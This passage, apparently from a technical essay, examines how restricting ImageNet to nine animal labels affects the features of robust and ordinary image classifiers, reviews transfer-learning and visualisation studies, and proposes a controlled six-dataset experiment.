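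The rows with 250,000 images are the closest to Restricted ImageNet in size. The network trained on 250 randomly chosen classes scored 3.5 points lower on PASCAL and 6.5 points lower on SUN than the one trained on the full dataset. For the same number of images, Huh and colleagues got similar results whether they removed whole classes or some images from every class. The largest gap between the two methods, 2.3 points on PASCAL, is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper gives 54.6 instead of 52.5 for what appears to be the same network. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) notes that studies disagree about whether the number of classes or the number of images per class matters more.

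Restricted ImageNet does not remove classes at random, however, so an experiment by Huh and colleagues is more relevant. They divided ImageNet into 522 mostly inanimate classes and 478 mostly living ones. A network trained only on the living half classified living things better than one trained on both halves and then given a last layer retrained for the living half. When they trained all the layers for much longer, images from the living half helped the network classify the inanimate half, but not the reverse. They suggest that this is because photographs of buildings and clothes often contain people, while photographs of animals less often contain buildings. A network seems to lose little from missing the inanimate classes, at least for recognising animals.

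Changing the dataset entirely has a larger effect. AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scenes, scored 53.8 on PASCAL, compared with 57.8 for a version trained on the 771 ImageNet classes that do not overlap with PASCAL's. Using Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues found that networks trained on Places had more channels that matched distinct concepts than networks trained on ImageNet. They suggested that recognising a scene requires recognising the objects in it. Both the images and the labels differ in each comparison, so the results do not show which is responsible.

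These results are better evidence about the layer as a whole than about its coordinates. Since any basis gives the same class scores, two pooled layers can be equally useful for a new task even if one has clear coordinates and the other only mixtures. Huh and colleagues also tested only one old architecture, trained in the ordinary way. Their results make it plausible that a restricted network keeps many general patterns, but do not show whether its coordinates look like those of a full-ImageNet network.

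### Engstrom's comparison with full ImageNet

Engstrom and colleagues address this question more directly by repeating their visualisations and representation matching with networks trained on all 1,000 classes. They call the results "nearly identical".

This supports their main claim that robust training makes a network's coordinates easier to visualise. On each dataset, the ordinary and robust networks were trained on the same images and labels, so the restriction alone cannot explain the difference between them. It could have increased the difference, for example by giving the robust network an easier task, but the difference also appears on full ImageNet.

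The similarity between the two robust networks is weaker evidence that they learned the same features. The method works about equally well on both, but the researchers judged this by eye and did not match coordinates between the networks. Both sets of pictures could look equally clear even if half the coordinates in one network showed parts of dogs and only a tenth did in the other.

They recovered photographs of unseen classes by matching pooled vectors, and this result is more informative about merged labels. If the pooled layer had kept only the information that determines the nine probabilities, the match would have fixed just eight numbers, since the probabilities sum to one. Eight numbers could hardly determine the appearance of an object that has no label. The robust layer therefore seems to contain far more information than its classifier uses, which is also evidence against complete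 collapse.

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the robust representation captures general features, not just those relevant to the classification task. This is reasonable for the vector as a whole. But they judged this result by eye too, and some unseen classes are closely related to seen ones. Sharks, for example, were left out of the "fish" class. The result is also little evidence about single coordinates, which could all be mixtures of features.

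### What a picture from a restricted network supports

If gradient ascent on a coordinate of the nine-class robust network produces stripes from several different seeds, this is good evidence that the network has learned to respond to stripes, and that training on 203 classes of animal with nine labels was enough to teach it this. Whether it uses stripes to classify images depends on how much the coordinate's weights differ between the nine classes.

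A missing pattern is harder to interpret. If none of the inspected coordinates shows wheels, this is probably because the training set contained no vehicle classes, so it would be wrong to conclude that robust networks do not learn wheels. Similarly, many coordinates may show dog faces only because many of the training images show dogs. Any statement about how common a pattern is should therefore name the training set.

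Class names need similar care. In some figures, Engstrom and colleagues print the network's predicted class beside the synthesised picture. The network can choose only among nine labels, all of them animals, so it gives even a picture of plain stripes an animal's name. The name shows which of the nine labels the network scored highest, not that the picture contains the animal. A network trained on the full ImageNet might have labelled the same picture "zebra" or "tiger".

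The results of searching for photographs that activate a restricted network also depend on which photographs are searched. Photographs from the nine classes show what a coordinate does on the kind of image it was trained on. A search of all of ImageNet may reveal that a coordinate for turtle shells also responds to helmets, but training never required the network to separate the two, so this response does not necessarily indicate a confusion in the network's intended use.

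### An experiment to separate the changes

Six training sets would be enough to test the changes one at a time and find out which one matters. All but the first would contain about 260,000 images, to separate the effect of the images' content from the effect of their number.

| Set | Images | Labels | Weight of each image in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 1,000 classes | 1,000 | Equal |
| B | All 1,000 classes, about a fifth of the images in each | 1,000 | Equal |
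| C | 203 animal classes | 203 | Equal |
| D | 203 animal classes (Restricted ImageNet) | 9 | Equal |
| E | 203 animal classes | 203 | Adjusted |
| F | 203 animal classes | 9 | Adjusted |

The adjusted weights make each of the nine animals count equally. If label $c$ combines $n_c$ of the original classes, each image with that label gets the weight $203/(9\,n_c)$, which is 0.19 for a dog and 7.5 for a frog. This keeps all the images, whereas reducing every label to the size of "frog" would discard most of them.

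Comparing A with B shows the effect of having fewer images, and comparing B with C shows the effect of having fewer kinds. C and D differ only in their labels, so comparing them shows the combined effect of merging labels and the unequal label frequencies this creates. Comparing E with F shows the effect of merging when the nine animals count equally. Set E is needed because adjusting the weights also changes the mixture of images that the network effectively learns from. If adjusting the weights changes the features by the same amount with 203 labels as with nine, the mixture of images explains the effect. If the change is larger with nine, the unequal label frequencies probably matter too.

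A seventh set could add images from the other 797 classes without their labels. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) describes robust training of this kind, with Restricted ImageNet as the task and images from the remaining ImageNet classes as out-of-distribution examples. If the resulting features were closer to those from set B, the missing images would matter even without their labels.

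For each set, the researchers would train ordinary and robust ResNet-50s from several random starting points, using the same attack for all the robust ones. Every network should get the same number of weight updates rather than the same number of passes through its data, because a pass through a smaller dataset contains fewer updates. Most of the software is available, since the robustness library can build a dataset from any grouping of ImageNet classes.

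The measurements would have to use the same photographs for every network, preferably the full ImageNet validation set. For each network, judges who don't know its training set would look at 80 randomly chosen coordinates and record whether each is recognisable and what it shows. Five networks per condition would give 400 coordinates per condition. A difference of about 7 percentage points between two conditions would then be statistically detectable, if networks trained from different starting points give similar results. The forced-choice test, with its control for elimination, would add a measure that relies less on the judges' impressions.

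Two measurements of the whole layer would help to explain the pictures. The first is how accurately nearest neighbours in the pooled layer identify the 203 original classes, which shows how much detail survives merging. The second is the ratio of the spread of pooled vectors within each of the nine labels to the spread between labels, on both training and test images. A fall in both from C to D would suggest that the merged labels cause partial collapse. If the judges also saw fewer breed-specific patterns in D, the individual coordinates would have lost detail too. If the layer lost detail but the pictures stayed the same, the nine-class pictures of Engstrom and colleagues would be a better guide to full ImageNet than the algebra suggests.

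Sets C to F are the best place to start because they separate the effect of merging from that of frequency. They also avoid robust training on all 1,000 classes, the difficulty that led researchers to restrict ImageNet.
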